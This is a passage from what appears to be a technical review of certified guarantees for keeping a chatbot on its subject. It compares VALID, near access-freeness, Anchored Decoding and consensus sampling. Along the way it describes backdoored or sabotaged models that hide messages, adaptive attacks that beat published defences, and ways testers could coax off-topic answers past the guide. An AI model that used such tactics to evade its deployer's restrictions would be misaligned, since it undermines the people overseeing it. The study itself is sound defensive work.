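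A domain certificate has to hold for the worst answer in the sample of out-of-domain answers, which is the one with the loosest limit. A deployer would probably pick an acceptable limit ε and then choose k so that the loosest limit in the sample equals ε. For a medical domain certificate of 10⁻⁵, with one try, the system had to refuse 15% of proper answers, even though most individual limits are far below 10⁻⁵.

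### Results on answers the model writes

A deployed system would judge its own model's answers, so Emde and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with answers generated by Llama. They gave it questions from PubMedQA and SQuAD and allowed one try. They describe the findings as consistent with the earlier ones. The threshold with the best separation now gave a median constriction ratio of 10⁴⁰, up from 10¹⁹.

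The detailed figures are less favourable. The next table shows how the constriction ratios of the out-of-domain answers, including their 10th and 90th percentiles, varied with the share of proper answers refused.

| Proper answers refused | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻¹⁹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁴³ |
| 5% | 10⁻⁴² | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶² |
| 10% | 10⁻⁸ | 10³³ | 10²²⁹ |
| 20% | 10³ | 10⁵⁰ | 10³⁰² |

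The range is enormous because the ratio multiplies with every token, so long answers produce extreme values in both directions.

With one try, an answer passes if its ratio is below 1. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the median is below 1, so more than half of the generated out-of-domain answers passed. On existing answers, the same false rejection rate allowed 99% of out-of-domain answers to be rejected. Rejecting at least 90% of the generated ones required rejecting somewhere between 10% and 20% of proper answers. The median ratio at the best threshold, 10⁴⁰, falls in the same range, between the last two rows.

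Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a similar but smaller decline in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, where they tested the published medical guide on a broader mixture of out-of-domain answers. The guide wrongly refused 2.7% of proper answers from existing collections and 9.4% of those written by Llama, while its rejection rate for out-of-domain answers fell slightly, from 92.4% to 90.5%. They attribute the decline to differences between the original answers and Llama's.

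For a health service, the relevant figures are those on generated answers. An out-of-domain answer that passes still has a certified limit on its probability, but that limit is higher than the generalist model's probability of writing the answer after an ordinary question. The certificate therefore does not reduce the user's chance of receiving that answer to such a question.

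## Staying close to safer models, alone or in a group

VALID compares a capable model with a small guide that never reads the question. Other methods use reference models that read the question and could answer it themselves. The deployer already believes these reference models are safe, and trusts the capable model only as far as it stays close to them. Researchers developed these methods to prevent copyright infringement and hidden sabotage, and none of the work below tests whether they keep a chatbot on its subject.

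### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, aim to limit the chance that a model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. They use a model trained without that work as a baseline. The baseline model could produce the text only by accident, which is normally very unlikely for a long text.

Write p for the model to be restricted, C for a copyrighted work and safe_C for a model that had no access to C. Then p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, every prompt x and every answer y,

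p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x).

With k = 3 bits, for example, no answer can be more than eight times as likely under p as under the safe model. Adding up the inequality over all the answers in a set E gives

p(E | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(E | x).

The set E could contain every text that a court would find substantially similar to C. This bound limits the total probability of E, while a domain certificate limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately.

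Training a separate safe model for every work would be hopelessly expensive, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and train one model on each half, q₁ and q₂. If each work appears in only one half, one of the two models has never seen it. A combined model that stays close to both is then close to a safe model for every work. Their simplest combination gives each answer the smaller of its two probabilities and divides by a constant Z(x), so that the results sum to 1:

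p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x).

Suppose q₁ recites one poem half the time, q₂ recites another poem half the time, and they otherwise behave alike. Each model gives the other's poem zero probability, so combining them removes both poems. The remaining answers double in probability, so k is 1.

### The rejection algorithm

Nobody can compute that minimum for every possible long answer. Vyas and colleagues therefore offer a second algorithm, CP-k, which Emde and colleagues later adapted into VALID. Like VALID, CP-k draws answers from a model p until one passes a test on the log ratio of two likelihoods. But CP-k requires the answer to pass the test against every safe model, applies k to the whole answer instead of each token, and allows unlimited tries.

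Let ν(x) be the acceptance rate, the probability that a single draw passes. Because the software keeps drawing until something passes, the probability of each passing answer rises from p(y | x) to p(y | x)/ν(x). The bound for the resulting model, p_k, therefore has an extra factor:

p_k(E | x) ≤ (2^k / ν(x)) × safe_C(E | x).

With k = 3 and an acceptance rate of one in four, the restricted model can be up to 32 times as likely as the safe model to produce something in E. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting k at the median of the log ratio, so that half of all draws pass and the extra factor, 1/ν(x), is only 2. VALID stops after T tries, so its limit contains T instead of 1/ν(x).

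They tested CP-k on an image generator whose training data included many copies of two pictures, which made up about 2% of the total. With a threshold of 500 bits, none of 2,000 sampled images was a copy, and the algorithm rejected only 3.5% of draws. This threshold allows an image to be up to about 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely as it would be under a safe model. They estimate that a safe model would produce one particular picture with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the limit for that picture is still only about 2⁻⁷¹⁸⁰.

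### A safe model that reads the prompt

Because the safe model reads the prompt, the user can influence its probabilities. Vyas and colleagues consider the prompt "print the following text" followed by all of C. The safe model will probably print C, so safe_C(C | x) is close to 1 and the bound allows p to print it too. They think this is reasonable because the user supplied the text, as someone might paste it into a word processor.

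Near access-freeness leaves a gap for a health service. If a user pastes in tax advice and the chatbot repeats it on request, the service has given out tax advice under its own name. VALID does not have this gap, whereas the limit under near access-freeness is only as good as the safe model's behaviour with the worst possible prompt.

### How a near access-free model can still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still let users copy its training data word for word.

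One proof shows that a model built by taking the smaller of two probabilities can still reproduce a work in full. Suppose a training method builds an ordinary language model together with a lookup table that links a description of each work's ideas, which copyright does not protect, to the full text. If the work c is in the first half of the data and a user types its description, q₁, the model trained on that half, gives c a probability of 1 and every other text zero. The other model, q₂, was trained without c and gives it a probability of perhaps 10⁻³⁰. The smaller probability is therefore 10⁻³⁰ for c and zero for every other text, so dividing by Z(x) raises c's probability to 1 and the combined model always outputs c.

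This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their k depends on the prompt. Here k is about 100 bits, so the theorem's upper bound on the probability is 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁻³⁰, or roughly 1, which rules nothing out.

Fixing one small k for all prompts does not solve the problem either. In Cohen's other proof, the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip. The restricted model flips a slightly biased coin, and the direction of the bias on each numbered prompt encodes one bit of the training data. With k = 0.1, it can give the correct bit with probability 0.536 instead of 0.5. One answer reveals almost nothing, but a user who repeats each prompt often enough and takes the majority answer can reconstruct the whole dataset with a probability above 99%.

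Cohen built both examples to break the definition, and accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in practice. But Cohen also describes some evidence that the protection can fail in real models. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked image generators by sampling repeatedly and keeping the output closest to a target picture, which raised the rate of infringing copies from 8.5% to 77.4%. Their version of CP-k differed from the original, so the theorem may not apply to it.

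Both problems also arise when the goal is to block out-of-domain answers rather than copyrighted text, and the lookup table then seems much less contrived. Suppose a health service combines two models, and one has learned some tax law. When a user asks about rental income, that model always gives tax advice and the other nearly always declines. Tax advice may be the only kind of answer to which both models assign any real probability, and dividing by Z(x) makes it likely again. Models with different training probably disagree most on off-topic requests, so a rule that must always produce an answer works worst on the requests it should block. Refusing after a fixed number of tries avoids this.

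The coin example shows that a limit on each answer does not limit what a user can collect over many answers. Someone could extract a guide to tax returns one harmless-looking sentence at a time.

Cohen proposes protecting "blameless" users, those who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never seen it. This idea is hard to apply to domain restriction, because the deployer of a health chatbot wants it to decline tax questions even though the person asking has done nothing wrong.

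### A budget for each token

More recent work applies the limit while the model is writing. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, run a risky model and a safe model side by side and draw each token from a mixture of the two:

mixture ∝ safe^w × risky^(1−w).

The software chooses the smallest weight w on the safe model that keeps the mixture within a budget of divergence from that model, and it carries any unused budget over to later tokens. The mixture therefore stays close to the risky model when the two models' predictions are similar and shifts toward the safe model when they differ sharply.

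On passages from novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one. With a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters beside a Llama model of 70 billion, generation took only about 1.1 times as long. The method is suitable wherever a trusted reference model exists, according to He and colleagues, so a health service could in principle use a model trained only on medical text. However, the chatbot would never decline to answer. Its response to a question about rental income would move towards the medical model's output, which might be nonsense.

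The standard version of the guarantee is also weaker than near access-freeness with the largest ratio. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio over the answers the system gives. Suppose the safe model produces something forbidden with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the limit for the whole answer is 10 bits. A limit on the largest ratio would cap the restricted system's probability at 2⁻⁹⁰, but a limit on the average allows about 10%, because a log ratio of nearly 100 bits on a tenth of the answers averages out to about 10. He and colleagues also prove a version for the largest ratio, which a deployer worried about rare failures should prefer.

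### Consensus sampling

Anchored Decoding requires the deployer to know which model is safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that some models in a group are safe, without knowing which. They worry about sabotage that can't be detected from the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. A saboteur's model gives its doctored picture a much higher probability than safe models do. So if several models give an answer similar probability, one bad model cannot have influenced it much.

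Write n for the number of models and s for the number that the deployer assumes to be safe. For a prompt x, the software does the following:

1. It picks one of the n models at random and has it write an answer y.
2. It computes the probability that each of the n models gives to y.
3. It accepts y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all n.
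4. If it rejects y, it starts again. After R rounds without an acceptance, it abstains.

If all the models give y the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the software always accepts y. If only one model gives y a high probability, the s smallest probabilities are tiny compared with the overall average, so the software almost always rejects y.

The risk bound holds for every prompt and every set U of unsafe answers:

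probability of an answer in U ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models),

where a model's risk is its own probability of giving an answer in U. The proof is short. In any one round, the chance of drawing y is the average of all n probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance ratio leaves the average of the s smallest. That cannot exceed the average over any particular s models, including the s safest. Adding up over U gives the limit for one round, and there are at most R rounds.

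The algorithm does not require a definition of U, and the bound holds even if an adversary controls the other n − s models.

How often the system abstains depends on how much the models agree. Let Z be the sum, over all possible answers, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. Each round then produces an answer with probability Z, so the abstention rate is exactly (1 − Z)^R. To turn this into a limit, Kalai and colleagues need a majority of safe models and a measure of their overlap, Δ. For each answer, take the smallest probability that any safe model gives it. The overlap is the sum of these values, which is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no answer in common. The abstention rate is then at most

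(1 − Δ/s)^R.

With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, this is 0.9^R. Getting it below 10% takes 22 rounds, which makes the risk limit 22 times the safe models' average risk.

### Three models and two answers

Suppose a health service runs three models, A, B and C, and assumes that two are safe. Only A and B keep to the domain. A user asks about rental income, and the two possible answers are a standard refusal and a piece of tax advice. The probabilities in this example are invented.

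| | Refusal | Tax advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 1% |
| Model B | 97% | 3% |
| Model C | 10% | 90% |
| Average of all three | 68.7% | 31.3% |
| Average of the two smallest | 53.5% | 2% |
| Chance of acceptance once drawn | 78% | 6% |

Picking a model at random would give the user tax advice 31% of the time, compared with 2% for one round of consensus sampling. The next table shows the results for more rounds.

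| Rounds, R | Refusal | Tax advice | Abstains | Proven limit on tax advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5% | 2.0% | 44.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 87.9% | 3.3% | 8.8% | 6% |
| 10 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 0.03% | 20% |

Model C still makes the software reject many good refusals, because it assigns the refusal a probability of only 10%. The proven limit on the probability of tax advice keeps growing with R, although the actual probability levels off at 3.6%.

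### Why long answers cause abstention

This example works well because models A and B nearly always give the same sentence. Two good answers about a child's fever will hardly ever match word for word, and each can be far more likely under the model that wrote it than under another. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. If two safe models out of three had an overlap of one in a million, bringing the limit on abstention down to one half would take about 1.4 million rounds and increase the risk bound by the same factor.

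The paper's image experiment avoids this difficulty. One of its three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture from that source, and by R = 4 it no longer abstained. But the other two sources were the same model sampled twice, so they overlapped completely.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on models trained to behave differently. They trained two models to end every answer with a joke, and gave one the unwanted habit of starting with "Eagle" and the other of starting with "Topaz". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests. In another experiment, where some models had learnt to give bad medical advice, it returned almost no medical answers. Narang and colleagues assumed that only one model was safe, the strictest setting, which makes abstention more likely.

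At each step, their alternative gives every possible next token the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, rescales these probabilities to sum to one, and samples a token from them. On the same joke task, this kept the joke in 305 of 320 answers and never produced the unwanted opening words, which would make it far more usable for a health service. But rescaling at every token can make an answer likely even when both models give it a very low probability, as in Cohen's lookup-table example, so the bound of R times the safest models' risk no longer applies.

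Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap instead. For example, large models could write short hints for a small, trusted model, which would then write the answer. They leave this mostly to future research.

### Answering without abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds but stores each rejected answer with its acceptance probability. If all R rounds fail, it enters a "trace phase", in which it keeps the s stored answers with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all of them if there are fewer than s. It then scores each of these answers by adding up the n − s largest probabilities that the models assign to it, and returns the answer with the highest score. Ignoring the smallest probabilities makes it harder for bad models to block a good answer by assigning it a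 probability near zero.

The risk bound gains a second term:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the probability that the trace phase returns something unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible, on the assumptions that most models are safe, that Z is above zero and that R is large. Those assumptions are not enough if Z is very small. The factor (1 − Z)^R is simply the rate at which ordinary consensus sampling would have abstained, and in the paper's own simulations with a safe majority that rate averaged 72%. The trace phase would therefore have chosen most of the answers, and the proof gives no useful limit on those.

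In the three-model example, one round of the new algorithm returns whatever the first model wrote, so the user receives tax advice 31% of the time, compared with at most 2% under ordinary consensus sampling. With three rounds, the user receives tax advice 5.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% under ordinary consensus sampling.

In the simulations, a safe model wrote the final answer for 83% of requests under the new algorithm, against 20% under ordinary consensus sampling. This "safe rate" counts every abstention as a failure. Safe models wrote about 72% of the answers that consensus sampling did return, so the difference is much smaller when its abstentions are excluded. The new algorithm had a clearer advantage when the unsafe models colluded, with a safe rate of 68% against 1.5%. None of these figures measures whether an answer was harmful, and the unsafe models were created artificially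 by altering the probabilities of real models.

Avoiding abstention may not help with domain restriction. A general assistant fails when it gives no answer, but a health chatbot should decline a question about rental income, and disagreement among its models is a useful reason to decline.

### What a health service would need

To use consensus sampling, the service would first need several models that already keep to the domain on their own, because the method's bound is a multiple of their risk. If it used three general models with system prompts, and each answered 5% of reworded tax questions, the bound with four rounds would be 20% on average, which is worse than the measured rate of any one of them. The method would give no protection against a particular wording that all three models answer every time.

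Such shared failures are likely. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker has to plant a backdoor in each model separately, while some jailbreaks work on many models. The results of Lei and colleagues on reworded questions are further evidence that shared failures are likely.

Narang and colleagues note that "agreement measures support, not correctness". They measured what happens as more of the models share a fault, using four models and a rule that required support from three. With one model trained on bad medical advice, 1 of 80 answers was bad. With two such models, 13 were bad, and with three, 36 were.

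Small models trained from scratch on medical text, like VALID's guide, would be safer members of the group, but they would also limit the quality of its answers. Consensus sampling rejects most answers to which only one model assigns a high probability, including excellent answers that only the most capable model could write. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because the most capable model could also be malicious. With near access-freeness, a single medical model could serve as the safe reference for a capable general model, provided that the medical model stayed within the domain on every prompt.

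The service would also need access to each model's probabilities, because each model has to score text that another model wrote. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* acknowledges that many commercial services do not reveal them. Some give a short list of the most likely next tokens. Narang and colleagues tried their token-level method on two such services, and the version that takes the smallest probability often abstained because the lists had no token in common. Models may also divide text into different tokens, a problem He and colleagues solve by comparing probabilities for each byte of text.

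Even a group that met all these conditions could agree on a wrong answer about a child's fever. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined a system in which several models try to agree on answers to medical exam questions over several rounds. On one standard set of questions, the models' final agreement was barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.512).

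## What a certified bound promises

The argument for certificates is that test results stop holding once attackers adapt, and the evidence for this is strong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their developers' tests, but the tailored attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the trusted request after any untrusted text, much as Lei and colleagues placed reminders after the user's message. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this sort of defence, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. None of the 12 proved robust, including Circuit Breakers, which held up comparatively well when Yunis and colleagues attacked it. The attackers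 wanted harmful text or control of the model's tools, but someone who wants free tax advice can adapt in the same way.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate can be true and still protect nobody. They discuss certified classifiers, where the certificate usually gives the distance an input can move before the predicted class changes. A classifier that gives the same output for every input earns a certificate everywhere, although its output is worthless. They also worry that deployers who trust a "guaranteed" defence will neglect other protections. VALID's certificate differs in that it covers every prompt instead of small changes to one, but certificates for language models can also be true but useless.

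### Any cap that ignores the prompt

For an answer y of N tokens, VALID computes the number

c(y) = 2^(kN) × G(y)

and returns y only if L(y | x) ≤ c(y). The number c(y) is a cap on the answer, and the deployer fixes it for every possible answer before the first user arrives. With up to T tries, no prompt can raise the chance of receiving y above T × c(y).

The proof requires only that the cap not depend on the prompt. Any rule that assigns a number to each answer without using the prompt therefore yields a valid certificate, even if the guide is bad or there is no guide at all. Emde and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from their proof.

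Suppose a deployer caps the probability of every answer, on any subject, at 10⁻²⁰. With one try, the system has a domain certificate of 10⁻²⁰ for any forbidden set, far tighter than the 10⁻⁵ that Emde and colleagues reached in their medical experiment. But this cap doesn't keep a health chatbot on topic. If the generalist model gives each token a probability of one half, an answer passes only if it has at least 67 tokens, so the system would allow long tax advice and reject short health advice.

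A classifier that reads only the answer also sets a cap of this kind, with a value of 0 for answers it rejects and 1 for answers it accepts. No prompt can make the system return a rejected answer, so the certificate for that answer is zero. VALID cannot give a certificate that low. If the classifier rejects every answer in the deployer's sample of forbidden answers, its domain certificate on that sample is also zero. A program that memorised the sample and accepted every other answer would have the same certificate and would not refuse any patients.

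The cap's value on forbidden answers that nobody tested therefore matters most. If a classifier wrongly accepts a passage of tax advice, the cap on that passage is 1, and a user can probably get it every time by asking the generalist model to repeat it.

Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this. One version of their method, PRISM, replaces the guide's likelihood in VALID's formula with a classifier's score. On a test with 900 mathematics questions, this version rejected all the mathematical answers and almost none of the medical ones. Zhang and colleagues say it could probably support a limit much tighter than 10⁻²⁰ without refusing any more proper answers. The same is true of any cap that separates a sample perfectly, because the deployer can lower the caps on the rejected answers without refusing more proper ones. The exponent then adds no information beyond the fact that the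 classifier sorted the sample correctly.

### What a true probability adds

A guide that is a language model has an advantage over an arbitrary cap because its probabilities for all possible answers add up to 1, so it cannot give every answer a high probability. The caps on all answers of N tokens therefore add up to at most 2^(kN). With k = 2 bits and 20 tokens, this limit is 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹². Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens can form roughly 10¹⁰² different texts of that length. At most about 10¹² of these, tested or not, can have a cap of 1 or more and so be unrestricted. A classifier has no such limit and may accept every text unlike those in its training data.

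This also follows from the mathematics alone, but it is weaker than it looks. Nearly all of those 10¹⁰² texts are gibberish, so a guide could satisfy the rule and still assign high caps to every sensible piece of tax advice. The sum limits how many texts can have high caps, but only training the guide on medical text gives a reason to expect low caps on tax advice in particular.

The budget also grows with the threshold. Since 128,000 is about 2¹⁷, a threshold of 17 bits makes the budget as large as the number of possible texts, and the rule then excludes nothing. The medical threshold of 5.35 is well below that, but Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 149.2 for one of their guides on the mathematics questions. They had trained this guide to make out-of-domain text as improbable as possible, so its caps were low on the kinds of text that the training reached. On any other text, the cap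 has an effect only if the guide gives each token an average probability below 2⁻¹⁴⁹, far lower than the 2⁻¹⁷ that comes from guessing at random among all tokens.

### One answer and the whole forbidden set

For a service that receives about 315 million requests a year and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, Emde and colleagues suggest a domain certificate of about 10⁻⁹. At that limit, each forbidden answer could appear about 0.3 times a year. But a set of 1,000 forbidden answers could produce up to about 315 bad answers a year without any of them exceeding its own limit.

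A thousand answers is a very small forbidden set. A piece of tax advice with ten places where either of two words would do has 1,024 versions, and one with thirty such places has about a billion. If the probability of each version is limited to 10⁻⁹, the limits for a billion versions add up to roughly 1, so the certificate would still hold even if the chatbot gave some version of that advice every time.

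An extreme case shows how far apart the two kinds of limit can be. In the earlier example of a ten-token tax answer, the guide gave each token a probability of 0.01 and the cap was about 10⁻¹⁴. Suppose a prompt makes the generalist model choose evenly among 25 suitable words at each of the ten positions, and the guide again gives each word a probability of 0.01. The advice then has about 10¹⁴ versions. Each has a probability of 0.04¹⁰ under the generalist model, which equals the cap, so every version passes. The user is certain to receive tax advice, although no single version is more likely than its certificate allows. Real sentences seldom offer 25 equally good words at every position, but the theorem does not rule this out.

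Emde and colleagues recognise the difference, but they consider it impractical to compute a limit on the whole of F. Most answers have limits far below the highest, and the true total, which nobody has computed, may be much smaller than these limits.

For a set A of answers that are all N tokens long, adding up VALID's limits gives

M(A | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(A),

where G(A) is the guide's total probability for the set. With k = 2, 20 tokens and one try, the factor in front of G(A) is about 10¹². The limit is below 1 only if the guide gives all forbidden answers of that length, taken together, a probability of less than about 10⁻¹². Bringing the limit down to 10⁻⁹ would take a total of 10⁻²¹. At the medical threshold of k = 5.35, even a limit just below 1 requires a total of less than about 10⁻³².

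A deployer could try to check this by letting the guide write texts and looking for forbidden ones. The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply to the chance that a model answers one fixed prompt with anything harmful. In its one-sided form, n samples without a failure show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below

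1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. Confirming a total of 10⁻¹² would take about three trillion samples, and someone would have to judge them all.

When Emde and colleagues set the threshold in their experiment to refuse 10% of proper answers, more than one in ten of Llama's off-topic answers still passed. Llama wrote those answers in response to ordinary questions, with no attack involved. If a deployer counts them as forbidden, no limit that holds for every prompt and covers the whole set of forbidden answers can be much below 10% for that system, however small the limits on individual answers are.

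Lei and colleagues found that models refused about 64% of plain out-of-domain questions on average. Any off-topic answer counted as a failure, whatever its wording, but the figure applies only to the prompts in the test. VALID's certificate holds for every prompt, but each certificate covers only one exact wording of an answer. It suits a deployer worried about a specific text, such as a libel about a named person, although the limits tend to be loosest for short texts. A measured refusal rate is closer to what a health service needs to know if it wants to keep its chatbot from giving tax advice in any wording.

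The bounds based on safer models do cover whole sets of answers. Vyas and colleagues can add up their inequality over any set because the factor 2^k applies to the whole answer instead of growing with every token. The factor can be small because their safe model reads the question, which brings the probability it gives a good answer closer to the capable model's. Kalai and colleagues likewise limit the risk of receiving any unsafe answer. If the safest models in a group have an average risk of 10⁻⁹ and the software makes up to four rounds, a service with 315 million requests a year should expect at most about 1.3 unsafe answers of any kind per year. But the safe models must be that reliable on the prompts users actually send, including attackers' prompts, and nobody has shown this for any group of models.

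### The sample behind a domain certificate

The worst answer in the sample sets the domain certificate, so the certificate depends heavily on which answers are sampled, and adding answers can only loosen it or leave it unchanged. The medical experiment focused on answers of at least ten tokens, although short answers tend to have the loosest limits and a user can ask for a reply in five words. In the computer science experiment, Emde and colleagues replaced the highest value in the sample with the 99.99th percentile to exclude meaningless repetitive strings. This is reasonable if such strings lie outside F, but the reported worst case then depends on a judgement about which extreme values to ignore.

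Zhang and colleagues tested the published medical guide against other forbidden samples, and its certificate became much weaker. With general knowledge answers as the sample, refusing 15% of proper answers had been enough for a limit of 10⁻⁵. With real conversations between people and chatbots, excluding medical ones, the system had to refuse more than half of proper answers to get any limit below 1. With mathematics problems disguised as medical stories, it had to refuse about 30%.

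A sample can still support a statistical statement about answers outside it. Suppose the sample contains 999 forbidden answers and a new one comes from the same source. By the ranking argument behind conformal calibration, the chance that the new answer has a looser limit than all 999 is at most 1 in 1,000. But an attacker does not draw answers from that source and has every reason to look for the exceptions. In practice, a domain certificate therefore combines a theorem about prompts with an ordinary test on answers, which has the usual weaknesses of testing on a sample.

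### Long answers are improbable anyway

Length alone can produce limits as small as the 10⁻¹⁰ that Emde and colleagues report. It also distorted their comparison between medical and general knowledge answers, because the medical answers were much longer. To correct for this, they kept only the lengths that were common in both groups, from 15 to 38 tokens, which covered 67% of the medical answers and 58% of the general knowledge answers. They then resampled each group with weights that gave both the same spread of lengths. The limits on out-of-domain answers became tighter and those on medical answers looser, so the guide was responding to more than length. But the analysis leaves out 42% of the out-of-domain answers, probably including most of the shortest ones, which are the hardest to certify. It also compares the two groups only with each other, so it does not show how much of a limit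 such as 10⁻¹⁰ comes from the guide and how much from length.

The other remedy, the constriction ratio, compares each limit with the generalist model's own likelihood for the same answer. For example, if the generalist model assigns a likelihood of 10⁻³⁰ to a 100-token tax answer, the flat cap of 10⁻²⁰ gives a ratio of 10⁻¹⁰. This is far below 1, so the cap does not restrict that answer at all.

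The ratio still depends on length, though. With one try,

log₂(constriction ratio) = N × (r − k),

where r is the answer's log ratio per token. The median of 10²⁴ in the medical experiment would correspond to a factor of about 16 per token in a 20-token answer, but only 4 per token in a 40-token answer. Dividing the logarithm by the number of tokens would make results from different domains easier to compare.

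When the ratio is above 1, it is the factor by which an attacker must reduce the answer's likelihood before the system will accept it. If the ratio is 10²⁴, the attacker needs a prompt that makes this exact answer 10²⁴ times less likely than the ordinary question does. This is a real obstacle for an attacker who wants one particular text, but one who would accept any of a trillion wordings can look for those with the lowest ratios.

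### Who is protected, and against what

A statistical guarantee on the rate of missed attacks is stronger than a plain test result but weaker than a limit that holds for every prompt. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use a general language model as a guardrail and search for the instructions that let through the most harmless requests while keeping the missed-attack rate below a level the deployer chooses. They collect labelled attacks, count how many each set of instructions misses, and compute an upper limit on the true rate. If one set of instructions misses none of 500 attacks, the limit is 0.6% at 95% confidence. If that set is one of 20 candidates, the limit rises to 1.2%, because the best of many candidates may have done well by chance.

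Jawad and colleagues tested the method on prompt injection and on attempts to extract secrets, but a health service could apply it to off-topic requests. This guarantee concerns the off-topic requests that get through, unlike the conformal limit in SCOPE. It holds only if future attacks are independent draws from the same source as the labelled ones, so it does not cover an attacker who studies the guardrail and changes tactics.

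Statistical guarantees can fail even without an attacker. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) examines thresholds for deciding when a model should answer. When the researchers moved from one collection of general knowledge questions to another, the system answered nothing, even after they added labelled examples from the new collection. In a separate calculation, 25 labelled examples were too few to certify an error rate of at most 10% at 95% confidence, even with no errors among them.

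*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts risk for services that handle far more requests than anyone can test. Its method estimates how likely each test query is to trigger the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to millions or billions of requests. This gives a deployer a better idea of yearly risk than a simple average does, but it relies on future queries resembling past ones.

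The table compares these guarantees as a health service might use them.

| Guarantee | Protects | Against | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured refusal rate | Deployer | Any off-topic answer to requests like those in the test | Users do not adapt to the defence |
| Conformal limit | Patients with proper questions | Wrongful refusal | Proper requests are exchangeable with the calibration set |
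| Certified miss rate | Deployer | Off-topic requests that get past the guardrail | They come from the same source as the labelled sample |
| Per-answer cap | Deployer | One exact answer, with any prompt | The software draws answers with the probabilities it computes |
| Domain certificate from a sample | Deployer | Each forbidden answer separately, with any prompt | No forbidden answer has a looser limit than the worst in the sample |
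| Closeness to a safe model | Deployer | Any forbidden answer | The safe model rarely gives one, even with the attacker's prompt |
| Consensus among models | Deployer | Any forbidden answer | Enough of the models rarely give one with that prompt |

Only the conformal bound limits how often the chatbot wrongly refuses a patient's in-domain question. A chatbot that refused every question would satisfy all the other bounds, so a deployer should never accept one of those without also seeing the false rejection rate.

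### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Emde and colleagues ran no attacks on VALID, so the most useful experiment would be to test it as Nasr and colleagues tested other defences, using attackers who know the design and have plenty of computing power. The attackers should also have the guide, since the theorem is supposed to hold even then.

Testers should try to elicit any usable tax advice, because trying to elicit one exact sentence would only confirm the theorem. They could ask the model to vary its wording, which spreads the probability over many versions, or to answer in a few words. They could also ask for tax advice in the style of a medical abstract, to which the guide model might assign a higher probability. These tests would give a success rate for the whole forbidden set, to report alongside the limits on single answers.

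The experiment also needs a comparison system. A classifier that reads only the answer is a fair choice, because it has a certificate of zero for everything it rejects. The researchers should train it for the same domain, set it to refuse the same share of proper answers, and give the attackers the same time. If VALID leaked much less tax advice, that would suggest that the guide's probabilities generalise better to untested answers than the classifier's decisions do. If both leaked equally, a deployer could ignore the exponents and choose whichever system costs less.

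Nazeri and colleagues offer an algorithm that can prove such failures occur. It explores part of the tree of possible continuations of a prompt, steering towards harmful ones, and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The sum is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of a harmful answer. The same idea should work for VALID if the search counts only complete tax answers that pass the test. A proven minimum of 5% for a prompt, for example, would show that the system gives tax advice to at least one in twenty users who send it, on average, even though every certificate on a single answer still holds.

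## How good the guide model has to be

VALID's limits are useful only if the guide gives medical answers a much higher likelihood than tax advice. Emde and colleagues argue that even a poor language model can do this. Because the guide only has to score text, they consider it relatively easy to train. They also see an advantage in training it only on text from the domain. A model that was never trained on instructions for building a bomb, for example, is extremely unlikely to produce a coherent set of them.

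Zhang and colleagues, who developed PRISM, disagree. They argue that many deployers have too little domain text to train a good language model from scratch, and that a guide trained this way struggles when off-topic text shares the domain's style or vocabulary. PRISM therefore starts with a model already trained on a large amount of general text and trains it further to separate the domain from everything else.

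### How small the guide can be

Emde and colleagues trained guides of three sizes on the same medical data and used each to judge answers from Llama-3-8B. The table shows constriction ratios for the out-of-domain answers at two false rejection rates. With one try, an answer passes if its ratio is below 1.

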